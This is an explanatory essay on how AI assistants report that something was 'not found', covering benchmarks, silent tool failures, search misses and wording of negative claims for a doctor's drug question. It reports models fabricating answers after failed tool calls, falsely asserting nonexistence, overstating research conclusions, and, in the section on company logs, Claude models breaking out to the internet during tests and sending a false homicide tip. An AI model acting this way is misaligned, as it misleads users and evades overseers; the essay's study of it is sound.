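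The remaining sets use American drug labels. One question is whether the full "Warnings and Precautions" section of the atropine label contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". A model given only the label's "Highlights" cannot determine this, and the Highlights include a printed notice that they do not contain everything needed to use the drug. With the rule and reasoning, the models correctly answered "unknown" on 85% to 100% of these items. The models did much better with a plain warning than with a hint.

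### Larger models that know what is complete

None of these three models is among the strongest available, so larger models might not have this problem. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested some larger models on a related task. Its prompts state which kinds of record are complete, so the model only has to apply that statement.

In one example, a record shows that a piece of software called Service F has passed its tests, but the record does not mention approval. A rule permits a service to go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. If the prompt describes its information about which services may go live as complete, the right answer to whether Service F may go live is "no". If the prompt leaves open whether that information is complete, the right answer is "unknown". Each of the 320 scenarios has three versions: everything open, everything complete,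 and only some kinds of record complete. The right answer changes between versions in 192 scenarios.

DeepSeek V4 Pro got all three versions right in 77.4% of those 192 scenarios, and Mistral Medium 3.5 in 78.5%. Both had overall accuracy above 93%, but a fixed strategy that never gets all three versions right can score 90%. The models' errors were mainly under-closure, which means treating a complete record as if it might be incomplete. When only some kinds of record were complete, they always correctly answered "unknown" about the incomplete ones, but answered "no" about the complete ones only 62% and 57% of the time. When choosing an action, they asked for more information in over a fifth of the cases where a complete record already justified a refusal.

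In the doctor's case, the assistant might therefore answer "unknown" even when it has an official register of every trial the manufacturer has started and a statement that the register is complete. This mistake is safer than a false "no", but it ignores the best evidence the doctor could have.

Llama 4 Maverick, an older model than either, got 99.3% of the scenarios right, which suggests that the items are clear and that neither age nor general ability determines how well a model does. Belardinelli and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Because every prompt specifies what is complete, their results also do not show how a large model would treat a "highlights digest".

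### Zero rows from a misunderstood query

In both benchmarks, the evidence is in the prompt. An assistant that works for a doctor has to fetch it through a tool, which can return nothing for reasons unrelated to whether the evidence exists.

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) queried a commercial people-search service. A search for people with the seniority "vp" at companies of 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 records. The same search with "vice_president" returned no records and no error message, because the service uses the term "vp". The service also expects a comma in the range of company sizes. When the researchers wrote "51-200" with a hyphen, it ignored the size limit and returned 160,884 records, the same number as a search with no size limit.

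Such failures depend largely on how a service publishes the values it accepts. Some services list them in a form that a program can check, and others describe them in a sentence for human readers. The researchers sent 219 altered queries to 27 vendors. All 111 queries whose values a program could check returned a proper error. Where only a sentence described the value, 44 of 61 queries failed silently, and the rest were variants that the server interpreted correctly. Of 721,320 parameters in public documentation, only 15.2% had any constraint that a program could check.

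Twelve language models then answered ordinary questions, such as how many people work in engineering roles at US companies. The documentation for the department field gave only one example, "executive", so the models guessed a reasonable word for the department and were often wrong. Ninety-four runs ended with zero rows. In 41% of them the model told the user that the people did not exist, and in 28% it did so without hedging. One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In another 12% of the runs the model made up a figure.

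Most answers included a hedge, for instance that the database might not cover all companies or that the filter might need a different value. Li and colleagues argue that a hedge leaves the problem to a user who knows even less than the model. The models retried with a different value in 11 of the 94 runs, and none of these retries worked. When looking for information security staff, for example, they tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the service's value for these people is "it".

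It is common knowledge that American companies employ engineers, so the models should have recognized these answers as absurd. A false "no" about trials of an obscure drug would be harder to spot. However, the researchers chose questions that would expose the gap, and they got no silent empty results when they repeated the experiment with two other vendors. The 41% describes what models do after such a failure, not how often one happens.

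The authors also declare a commercial interest, since they are affiliated with the company that runs Monid, the service through which they reached the vendors. They point out that their findings do not reflect well on Monid's suppliers. But Monid's checking software raised 110 of the 111 proper errors, so the study makes such a service look useful. They have published a record of every call, so others can check the individual results.

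The remedy they tested takes little work. When they added the accepted values to the field's machine-readable description, failures on that field fell from 88 out of 88 attempts to 0 out of 89.

Scientific databases have similar gaps. ToolUniverse is a collection of software that connects AI agents to such databases. In an audit of 15 of them, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, confirmed 91 silent failures. They traced 52 to the databases' own programming interfaces and 25 to the connecting software, and only a few to the agent's reading of the result. Three of their cases bear directly on absence:

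- On ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of trials, the website displays "No Results Posted" when researchers have not submitted results. The tool reports success and returns an empty field, which could mean several things.
- An agent had to find studies with "FDAAA 801 Violations", which are breaches of an American law on reporting trials. It searched for the whole phrase and found nothing, because the term that works is "FDAAA 801".
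- On CTIS, the European register, an agent received one page of results and took it for the complete set.

The auditors searched for suspected failures, so the figure of 91 out of 198 test cases is not an estimate of how often such tools fail.

Agents answer honestly when a tool reports an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and had the tool return something unusable every time. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model asserted a value that the result did not support or gave a false reason for declining. No answers were dishonest when the tool returned an error status, compared with 8.1% when it returned an empty result and 45.3% when it returned the status "ok" with a blacked-out value.

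Requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. This works if the model can detect that the result is unusable. It would probably help less with the "vice_president" query, since zero rows is a valid answer to many questions. Partial results are hard to detect for the same reason. In *When Tools Fail*, agents almost never repeated a call after receiving partial data, and even the model that fabricated least did so in 27.2% of those runs.

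*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) attributes most fabrication to agents using tool results without questioning them. Agents that retried a failing call mostly gave honest answers.

### When the search tool reports a miss

A ranked search always returns results, even when none are relevant, so the model gets no sign that the search has failed. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) studied what happens when the search tool reports that it found nothing relevant.

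The researchers started with an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and 557 questions whose answers it contained. For each question, they made a second version of the index without the relevant articles or any other passage that contained the answer, so a model could answer correctly only from memory. The ordinary search tool then returned five irrelevant passages, while the altered tool returned a short message with the code "NULL_RESULT" and an explanation that the search had found nothing reliable and that the index might lack the information.

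For three models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the message raised the average rate of abstention (answering "unknown" or something equivalent) from 24.4% to 83.7% and reduced wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. A system prompt instructing the models to answer "unknown" when they had no supporting evidence raised abstention only to 32.3%. After the message, the Qwen models abstained on at least 90% of the questions, but Haiku abstained on only 34% of one set and 80% of the other.

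The wording mattered too. These are the average abstention rates for the same three models:

| What the tool returned | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Five irrelevant passages | 24.4% |
| The passages, with a warning that they may be irrelevant | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| The code "NULL_RESULT" | 79.5% |
| The code and the explanation | 83.7% |
| The code, the explanation and advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

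A warning attached to irrelevant passages barely helped, because the models kept using the passages. The added advice affected Haiku the most, raising its abstention rate from 34% to 70% on the set that was harder for it.

The average abstention rate of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, and they answered from memory instead. They were right without any supporting passage on 39% of the questions and gave wrong or hedged answers on about 43%. The scoring matched strings of text, so it probably counted some correct answers as wrong. The instruction in the system prompt worked better on these two models but raised their abstention only to 17.3%. Search-R1, a model trained to search, abstained less than 1% of the time and often reported finding things that no search had returned. For example, after four messages that there were no reliable results, it wrote "I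 found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius."

Whether answering from memory is a fault depends on the question. A model can use memory to tell someone who Laertes's father was, but not to tell them whether any document in a corpus mentions a trial, because its memory is outside the corpus. It might recall the 2019 trial in forty children and answer "yes" when no document in the corpus reports it. It might also recall no such trial and answer "no" without having searched properly, and the doctor could not distinguish this answer from one based on a proper search.

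The study measured only whether models gave up, not whether they stated that something did not exist, because its questions asked for names, places and similar facts. The tool was also given information about which answers were missing, because the researchers had deleted them, whereas a real tool has to infer this. For Qwen3-8B, a detector based on the search engine's relevance scores reported a miss in only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. A stricter detector, which used a language model to judge each passage, caught 61% and 71%, but it also reported a miss at least once in more than a quarter of the questions that the index could answer.

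### Pages that the model never opened

A model can also find relevant pages without reading them. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as football transfers, company results and new text on drug labels. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a light model from OpenAI, about these facts and let it use its normal web search. In 53.6% of the runs, it answered from the short extracts in the search results without opening any of the pages.

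On August 8, 2026, for example, a language model was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, received 18 results, opened none, and answered "yes" with a link to an old article on PayPal's site. The answer was wrong because Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on March 1.

In a controlled version, Luna and six other model configurations received the same ten results for each question, including a page with the right answer. The share of runs in which a model opened no pages ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%. Answers based on extracts alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. For sports questions, the open-weight models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%.

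Those comparisons don't prove that skipping the page caused the errors, since a model may skip it more often on certain kinds of question. A test with 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs gives stronger evidence. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of the claims when it had to find the page itself, and none when the researchers put the page in the prompt. Providing the page doesn't always prevent errors, though, since it only reduced Qwen3-8b's from 16 to 8 out of 49.

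Walters and colleagues measured outdated answers rather than claims of absence, but their data on extracts suggest that the danger is greater for claims of absence. The extracts contained the current figure or name for 45 of the 50 finance questions, but the new wording for only 5 of the 62 drug-label questions. A model that relied on the extracts would usually miss a new warning on a drug's label, and could then report that there was none even though the page containing it was among its results. An extract is no more likely to include the ages of twelve patients from a table on the fifth page of a paper.

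### What a tool should return with an empty result

A designer can remove several of these errors without changing the model. The most useful step is to state a result's coverage plainly, since the models in CROWN-QA handled coverage well when it was stated but badly when it was only hinted at. A tool that returns 20 results out of 3,000 should include both numbers. It should also list the values that each field accepts, reject any other value with an error, and never drop a filter without notice.

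An invented trial register could answer the doctor's assistant like this:

> None of the 1,150 entries for this drug has the age group "child", but 90 give no age group. The accepted age groups are "child", "adult" and "older adult". The search covered every entry in the register as of June 30, 2026.

The reply shows that the register parsed the query correctly and completed the search. The assistant cannot yet answer "no", because any of the 90 entries without an age group might be a trial in children. If the register had returned only "0 results", the assistant would have had no reason to open those entries.

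Tools that rank passages by relevance cannot give such a definite report. They can still report a probable miss, but some of these reports will be false alarms, and the designer has to choose how many to accept. A false alarm deprives the user of an answer that the index could have supplied. It does less harm for a claim of absence, as long as the model treats it as a reason to search again and not as proof that nothing is there. The evidence on wording also suggests putting the instruction in more than one place, because Haiku responded more to advice in the search result and Opus 5.5 more to the system prompt.

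### How much a "not found" is worth

The error rates from CROWN-QA give a rough idea of how often a model's "no" is justified by its evidence. Let c be the share of questions for which the evidence is complete, u the under-closure rate and o the over-closure rate. When the evidence contains no sign of the thing, the justified share of the model's "no" answers is:

c(1 − u) / [c(1 − u) + (1 − c)o]

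When asked a plain question, Haiku had u = 0.118 and o = 0.408. If the evidence is complete half the time, as in the synthetic part of the benchmark, about 68% of its "no" answers are justified. If the evidence is complete only a tenth of the time, about 19% are. Stating the rule and asking for reasoning raises the 19% to about 45%. These figures assume that the error rates stay the same outside the benchmark, which they may not. An unjustified "no" can also still be true. Evidence from an ordinary web search is hardly ever complete, so a "no" based on one deserves little trust, even from a model that does fairly well on the benchmark.

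The doctor can learn more from the record of the search than from how confident the answer sounds. The record should show each query with its filters, the number of results, and which pages the model opened. One search with no pages opened is very weak evidence of absence. If a filtered search returned nothing, running it again without the filter shows whether the filter was responsible, but the model must not report the unfiltered results as if they had passed the filter. One model in the SilentProbe experiment dropped its filter in this way and received 42,619,384 records.

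Searching for trials of other drugs in children can reveal a broken filter as well as a badly chosen corpus. If the register is known to hold such trials and the same age filter finds none, the first result is no evidence about the doctor's drug.

Developers can build the same demand into their tests. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for evaluating AI agents, includes questions such as whether anyone wrote a report after a particular incident. An agent that correctly answers "no" passes only if it also looked where the report would have been. A test that scored only the answer would reward an agent that said "no" without searching.

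## Wording the claim so that readers keep the limit in view

Suppose a model read all 10,000 documents, a person checked the ones it flagged, and neither found a trial in children. The doctor may read only one sentence about the search, so that sentence has to include the limit on the claim.

### A pattern for each statement

The table gives patterns for the three statements about documents, with invented details for the doctor's question. "The July corpus" means the 10,000 documents.

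| Statement | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Our search returned nothing | Our search of [source] for [terms] on [date] returned no [kind of document]. | "Our search of MEDLINE for the drug's name and 'children' on July 2, 2026, returned no trial reports." |
| No document in the corpus mentions it | None of the [number] documents in [named corpus] reports [the thing]. | "None of the 10,000 documents in the July corpus reports a trial of the drug in anyone under 18." |
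| No document anywhere mentions it | We believe that no document anywhere reports [the thing], because [reason]. | "We believe that no document anywhere reports a trial of the drug in children, because three large trial registers list none and two specialists know of none." |

The pattern for the corpus states the result as a fact. If a model did the reading, the assistant should add its test result, such as "The model found all 60 reports we planted." The pattern for "anywhere" begins with "we believe" because nobody can check every document. "To our knowledge" expresses the same uncertainty, but readers can't tell how much the writer knows, so the reason at the end of the sentence matters more than the opening.

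Making the documents the subject of the sentence also helps. Suppose the assistant writes, "There are no reports of a trial in children in the July corpus." If an editor cuts the last four words, the sentence is still grammatical but now covers everything ever written. Cutting the same four words from the recommended version leaves "None of the 10,000 documents reports a trial", which still covers only a limited set.

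Marson Smith, Ware and colleagues (2020) point out in *Claims of ‘no difference’ or ‘no effect’* that many people read only the abstract of a systematic review, so these readers miss a limit that appears only in a methods note. Even a warning right beside the claim may not be enough. *“Not found” is not “does not exist”*, a 2026 blog post, describes an inventory note that listed two unpublished drafts as stale copies of published articles and marked them for deletion. The note warned that nobody had independently confirmed an earlier check, but the blogger had to go back to the files and their history to establish that the drafts were not copies.

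The same post describes an AI agent that searched a chat workspace for an event, got no results and told its user that the event had never happened. It had happened, but the agent had typed a display name into a field that required an ID. The post recommends wording such as "No matching record in this channel between March 3 and March 10". That sentence could still be wrong if the filter was broken, but the user would know which channel and dates to check.

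### Why readers hear more than the sentence states

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) how people can communicate more than their words literally mean. In one of his examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has literally said only where the garage is, but the driver concludes that it is probably open and has petrol to sell, because otherwise the remark would be irrelevant.

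A doctor who reads "No document in our collection mentions a trial in children" might reason in a similar way:

1. I asked about children, and the assistant has told me about some documents.
2. The assistant is trying to help, so it must think that the absence bears on my question.
3. The absence bears on my question only if these documents would probably have mentioned a trial.
4. If they would not, the assistant could have warned me, and it didn't.
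5. So there has probably been no trial.

Sensible people normally read this way, but if the collection is poorly suited to the question, the assistant has misled the doctor, even though its sentence was true and stated the limit.

Another of Grice's principles, that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs, can lead readers to the opposite conclusion. A reader who notices the words "in our collection" may wonder why the assistant didn't write that there had been no trial, and conclude that it didn't know enough to say so. The reader's conclusion probably depends on how noticeable the limit is. Readers are more likely to ask which documents are meant when they see "none of the 10,000 documents" than when they see "no evidence".

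Grice also observed that a speaker can cancel such an inference without contradiction. The passer-by can add that the garage is closed on Sundays. Likewise, the assistant can add, "The collection has no journals on children's medicine, so it could easily lack such a trial." If the collection covers the question well, the assistant should say that instead. If the assistant says neither, the doctor will still make some assumption about the coverage, and it may be wrong.

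### What "no evidence" can mean

Readers cannot tell from the phrase "there is no evidence" whether anyone has looked. In *EBM's Six Dangerous Words* (2020), an essay on evidence-based medicine (EBM) that the medical journal *JAMA* first printed in 2013, the physician R. Scott Braithwaite counted 3,055 uses of "there is no evidence to suggest" in MEDLINE. Braithwaite calls the phrase "ambiguous while seeming precise". For example, it is technically correct to say there is no evidence to suggest that looking both ways before crossing a street reduces deaths, because nobody has formally tested it.

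Braithwaite says a doctor who uses the phrase may mean that a treatment has proved useless, that the evidence is inconclusive, or that the decision is a close call that depends on the patient. These meanings call for different decisions. An insurer, for example, could refuse to pay for an untested treatment as though it had failed. Braithwaite wants doctors to drop the phrase and write, for instance, "scientific evidence is inconclusive, and we don't know what is best". Adding an adjective, as in "there is no clear evidence", does not help much. *Definitely Maybe*, a conference abstract about medical reviews, objects that such phrases are subjective and "lack meaning without further qualification".

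Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, recommend first asking whether "no evidence" means no information at all. If there are data, the next question is how large an effect they can rule out. Altman and Bland describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins that had 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their results were compatible with a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

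Such misreadings can delay a useful treatment. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a statistically significant benefit, yet the combined data showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland write that because so many results were non-significant, doctors took a long time to appreciate the value of streptokinase, the main drug in these trials.

Reviewers have become more careful, at least with the most obvious phrases. Alderson and Chalmers reported in 2003 that 259 of 1,212 abstracts (about 21%) from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, contained unqualified claims of "no difference" or "no effect". Marson Smith and colleagues repeated the survey for 2017 and found such claims in 36 of 460 abstracts (7.8%), though part of the drop may come from the later survey's stricter procedure. They also found 71 other wordings,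 such as "does not affect", that most of a panel of six experienced colleagues judged unacceptable. Neither survey tested what readers understood.

"No studies exist" can also claim too much, because a review can include no studies even though several exist. The reviewers may have rejected them, or the studies may still be running. *Empty Reviews* (Yaffe, Montgomery and colleagues, 2012) reports that 376 active Cochrane reviews, or 8.7%, included no studies in August 2010. Cochrane had no specific guidance on how to report this. Because an empty review doesn't mean that no studies exist, Yaffe and colleagues also looked at how many excluded, unassessed and ongoing studies these reviews listed.

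The next table rewrites some faulty sentences. All the details are invented, and each row supposes different facts.

| Faulty sentence | What the reader can't tell | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no evidence that the drug is safe for children." | Whether anyone has tested it | "None of the 10,000 documents in the July corpus reports a trial in children, so they cannot show whether it is safe." |
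| The same sentence, after two small trials | How much the trials could have detected | "The two trials in the July corpus included 31 children, too few to detect rare harms." |
| "No studies exist." | Whether the reviewers found nothing or rejected what they found | "We found 14 studies in children and excluded them all because none had a comparison group." |
| "Use in children has never been reported." | Which reports the writer checked, and how far back | "No document in the July corpus, which starts in 2015, reports use in children." |
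| "The drug does not affect growth." | Whether a study ruled out an effect or merely failed to find one | "The only trial in the July corpus that measured growth could not rule out a loss of 2 cm a year." |

One-word labels are harder to fix because they leave no room to state a limit. On a website of Paul Erdős's mathematical problems, for example, "open" means only that the site's owner knows of no solution.

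### What summaries leave out

Even a well-placed limit can disappear when a language model summarises the text. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries, written by ten models, of 200 abstracts from leading journals and 100 full medical articles. They classed a text's conclusions as broad if it stated a result about a whole category of people or things without words like "some" or "most", put a result in the present tense, or turned a result into a recommendation. They judged only whether the summaries went further than the originals, not whether the broader claims were true.

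One example is a negative result from a trial in which people who drank caffeinated coffee did not have significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat than people who avoided caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. The present tense turned a result about one trial into a claim about coffee in general.

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts had broad conclusions, and how many of the models' summaries of those abstracts did. For the last column, the researchers told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies.

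| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model in the table except Claude, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as telling people not to think of something makes them think of it, but they did not test this. The request also didn't specify which details to keep.

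For the full articles, the study compared three of the models' summaries with those written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. Those experts write for other doctors, so the gap might be smaller if the models were compared with press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested newer systems on a harder task, writing reports from many sources. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent gathered support from the cited documents and another gathered evidence against it or limits on it. A model then judged whether the conclusion was stronger or broader than the evidence allowed. One recurring fault was "scope expansion", in which a report drops the conditions under which a result held. All seven systems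 materially overstated at least 22% of their conclusions on every set of questions, and Gemini Deep Research overstated 85% to 93%. These rates may be too high, because when the model found a material overstatement, a human judge agreed only 62% of the time.

Singha Roy and colleagues also tried to fix the problem in two systems. Normally, GPT-5.6 Luna overstated 29% of its conclusions and Claude Sonnet 5 61%. Instructions to match each claim to its evidence lowered these figures to 26% and 44%. Supplying the full text of the cited documents instead lowered them to 23% and 51%, and doing both lowered them to 12% and 25%. So a model needs the text that contains the limits as well as an instruction to respect them. Claude did well at summarising single abstracts, but Sonnet 5's results suggest that this may not carry over to reports that combine many documents.

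Neither study looked at claims of absence, but a summariser could easily shorten "None of the 10,000 documents in the July corpus reports a trial in children" to "There have been no trials in children". To make this less likely, the assistant can give the summariser the corpus description and ask it to keep the corpus's name in every negative sentence. A program can then find each summary sentence containing "no", "none", "not" or "never", and a person can check that it still names the corpus.

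### Labels for silence and contradiction

Fact-checkers often reduce their findings to labels, which can also omit the limit. If the only labels are "supported" and "not supported", a claim that the source contradicts gets the same label as one the source never mentions.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. They then used another model to check claims from samples of these articles against Wikipedia and other websites. The checker had three labels:

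- **Supported:** the evidence states the claim, or the claim follows directly from it.
- **Refuted:** the evidence contains a positive statement that contradicts the claim.
- **Insufficient:** the evidence does not address the claim, or addresses only part of it.

A claim that a school opened in 1920 is refuted if the evidence gives 1850. If the evidence states only that the school is in Paris, it is insufficient. Under the instructions, silence must never count as refutation. As a safeguard, a program searches the checker's explanation of each "refuted" verdict for phrases such as "does not mention" and changes the verdict to "insufficient" if it finds one. It changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts. The program could wrongly change a verdict, for example if the checker wrote that a source "does not mention 1920 and gives 1850".

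For articles by GPT-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the checker labeled 68.4% of the claims "supported", 1.2% "refuted" and 30.5% "insufficient". Without the third label, nearly a third of the claims would have looked wrong. The checker was least reliable on "refuted". A human expert agreed with 27 of 33 "refuted" verdicts based on Wikipedia and 7 of 10 based on other sites, compared with 31 of 33 and 9 of 10 for "insufficient".

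The rule suits Wikipedia, which is not meant to contain every fact about a school. It is too cautious for a complete source, such as the official register of the manufacturer's trials, because a checker would still answer "insufficient" when the register omits something. The assistant could therefore add a label for omissions from a complete source, and name the source in every label: "a document in the July corpus contradicts this", "a complete register omits this", and "no document in the July corpus mentions this".

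### Keeping the text readable

Repeating the dates, languages and databases in every sentence would make a page tiring to read, and readers might start skipping the limits altogether. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar objection to hedging from ChatGPT-5. When surveyed on how best to report a clear result from one study, ChatGPT-5 chose a bare statement such as "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time. The reason it gave was that hedges dilute the message and make it harder for non-experts to interpret.

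Only 6% of the 432 people surveyed chose the unqualified statement, while 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". Respondents also disliked vague caution, and one objected that nobody needs a study to say that a treatment "might" work.

In another part of the survey, people and models rated 18 research conclusions on five-point scales. On average, they rated past-tense versions as narrower in scope than bare present-tense ones, by 0.36 points, and very slightly more credible, by 0.05 points. They also rated versions with "might" or "the study suggests" as narrower, but 0.14 points less credible. None of the 18 conclusions was a claim of absence, so the results are only a rough guide here. They suggest that a writer can narrow a claim without losing the reader's trust, provided that the limit is specific. For example, a writer could replace the vague "The drug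 may not have been tested in children" with "We found no trial in children in the July corpus", which reports what somebody did.

The writer can avoid most of the repetition by describing the corpus once, giving it a short name, and using that name in every negative sentence. An invented report might read:

> The July corpus consists of 10,000 English-language documents about the drug, dated January 2015 to June 2026. The appendix describes it in full. No document in the July corpus reports a trial in children, though two announce plans for one. No document in the July corpus reports a trial in people over 80.

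"No document in the July corpus reports a trial in children" is only two words longer than "There is no evidence of a trial in children". The writer should repeat the main limits wherever people may read the claim on its own, such as in an abstract, a headline or a chatbot's answer. A claim that covers only part of the corpus, such as the register entries, should name that part.

The name for a body of sources should not exaggerate its coverage. "The July corpus" is dull, but a reader who has forgotten what it covers can tell that it refers to a particular set of sources and look it up. A reader who sees "the Global Drug Evidence Base" may assume that it contains everything.

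## What a corpus-limited claim tells users about the world

Anyone with the frozen copy can check the claim "No document in the July corpus reports a trial in children", but the claim covers only 10,000 files, and the doctor asked whether there has been such a trial anywhere.

A further objection is that the writer chooses the limit, and can always pick one narrow enough to make the claim safe. This leaves the doctor to deal with the uncertainty about the world, though the doctor usually knows less about the corpus than the writer does. An assistant that limited every claim to what it had read could avoid nearly all false statements and still rarely help anyone reach a decision.

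How far the objection succeeds depends on what the user needs and on how much the corpus reveals about the world.

### What the user needs

Sometimes the user's question is about the corpus itself. A tenant who asks whether a lease bans pets wants to know about one document, and reading it answers the question. A question can also be about a drug label itself, but an assistant can easily misjudge whether that is what the user wants. "The label does not mention kidney damage" answers a lawyer who is investigating what the manufacturer disclosed, but not a patient who wants to know whether the drug damages kidneys.

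In other cases the user is entitled only to a reasonable search. A court in a FOIA lawsuit asks whether the agency searched adequately, not whether the record exists. An ethics committee might require anyone who proposes a trial in children to search four named registers first. A researcher who searches them properly and finds nothing has met the requirement, even if a forgotten trial turns up later.

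An argument from ignorance draws a conclusion from a lack of evidence. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* contends that some of these arguments are convincing even when nobody can assume that the truth would have been discovered. The presumption of innocence seems to work this way. A court acquits a defendant when the prosecution fails to prove guilt, even though some guilty people leave no proof. The acquittal determines how the state will treat the defendant, but it doesn't establish that the defendant is innocent.

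A doctor about to prescribe the drug to a six-year-old needs to know about the open world. If a trial found that the drug harms children's hearts, the language of the report makes no difference to the patient. Inventors and researchers who claim to be the first to do something are in a similar position. For these users, a scoped claim is useful only as evidence about the open world, so they need to know how strong that evidence is.

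### A company's claims about its own logs

Three disclosures from 2026 suggest that a company searching its own logs is in a harder position than the tenant, even though a computer records each step automatically and the company has all the files.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in one run) in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic reported in September that this scan had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. The company found these in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates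 AI models, and they contained a fourth incident. The July statement that the company had found three incidents was true, but a reader who concluded that there were only three would have been wrong.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others "of similar or worse severity".

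The scan found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, but this is a weak test, since a scan that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from cybersecurity tests built by one partner, so the scan might do worse on other kinds of incidents. The review would also have missed any run that reached the internet without leaving any of the signs the first scan looked for.

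On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more cases. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one from July 18, in which a Claude model that was performing example tasks on random webpages sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The tip predates the September report but does not show that the report was wrong, because the transcript may have been outside the 481 million, or Anthropic may have judged a false tip less severe than a break-in. The September claim covers only certain transcripts and a certain level of severity, and outsiders cannot check either limit without access to the logs. METR's agreement gives it wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

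According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is sensible, because if nobody has tested a monitor, its failure to flag anything is weak evidence that nothing happened.

### Calculating what an empty search shows

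For the doctor, the July corpus is only evidence about something larger. Suppose that at most one relevant source exists, and let p be the probability, before the search, that it does. Let c be the corpus's coverage and s the search's recall. There are three possibilities:

- The source exists and the search finds it, with probability pcs.
- The source exists and the search misses it, with probability p(1 − cs).
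- The source does not exist, with probability 1 − p.

An empty result rules out the first possibility. The other two have a combined probability of 1 − pcs, so the probability that the source exists after all is:

P(source exists | nothing found) = p(1 − cs) / (1 − pcs)

With coverage of 0.8 and recall of 0.9, an empty search lowers a prior probability of 0.5 that the source exists to about 0.22, but it lowers a prior of 0.9 only to about 0.72. This is because the empty result multiplies the odds by 1 − cs, which is 0.28 here, whatever the prior. Even odds become 0.28 to 1, while odds of 9 to 1 become about 2.5 to 1. A doctor who was nearly certain that somebody had published a trial in children should still think it likely after an empty search.

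| Coverage | Recall | Prior of 0.1 becomes | Prior of 0.5 becomes | Prior of 0.9 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.88 |

In the last row, somebody has read every document without a mistake, so the claim about the corpus is certain. Yet a doctor who started with a probability of 0.5 has lowered it only to 0.44. The objection is therefore right about corpora with low coverage, however carefully the writer searched them, but it becomes much weaker as coverage approaches 1.

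The prior can come from similar cases. If researchers have published trials in children for 12 of 20 comparable drugs, a reasonable prior is 0.6, which falls to about 0.30 with the first row's coverage and recall. The doctor should set the prior without using the search result, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

The formula assumes that a search always comes up empty when no source exists. But the search could instead find a document stating that nobody has tested the drug in children. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) allows for this by distinguishing sources that affirm the claim, deny it, or contain nothing either way. Finding nothing either way is slightly weaker evidence of absence when the search could have found an explicit denial. Suppose it would find one 20% of the time if there were no trial. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds by 0.28/0.8,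 or 0.35, and a prior of 0.5 falls to 0.26 instead of 0.22.

### Several sources, and misses that go together

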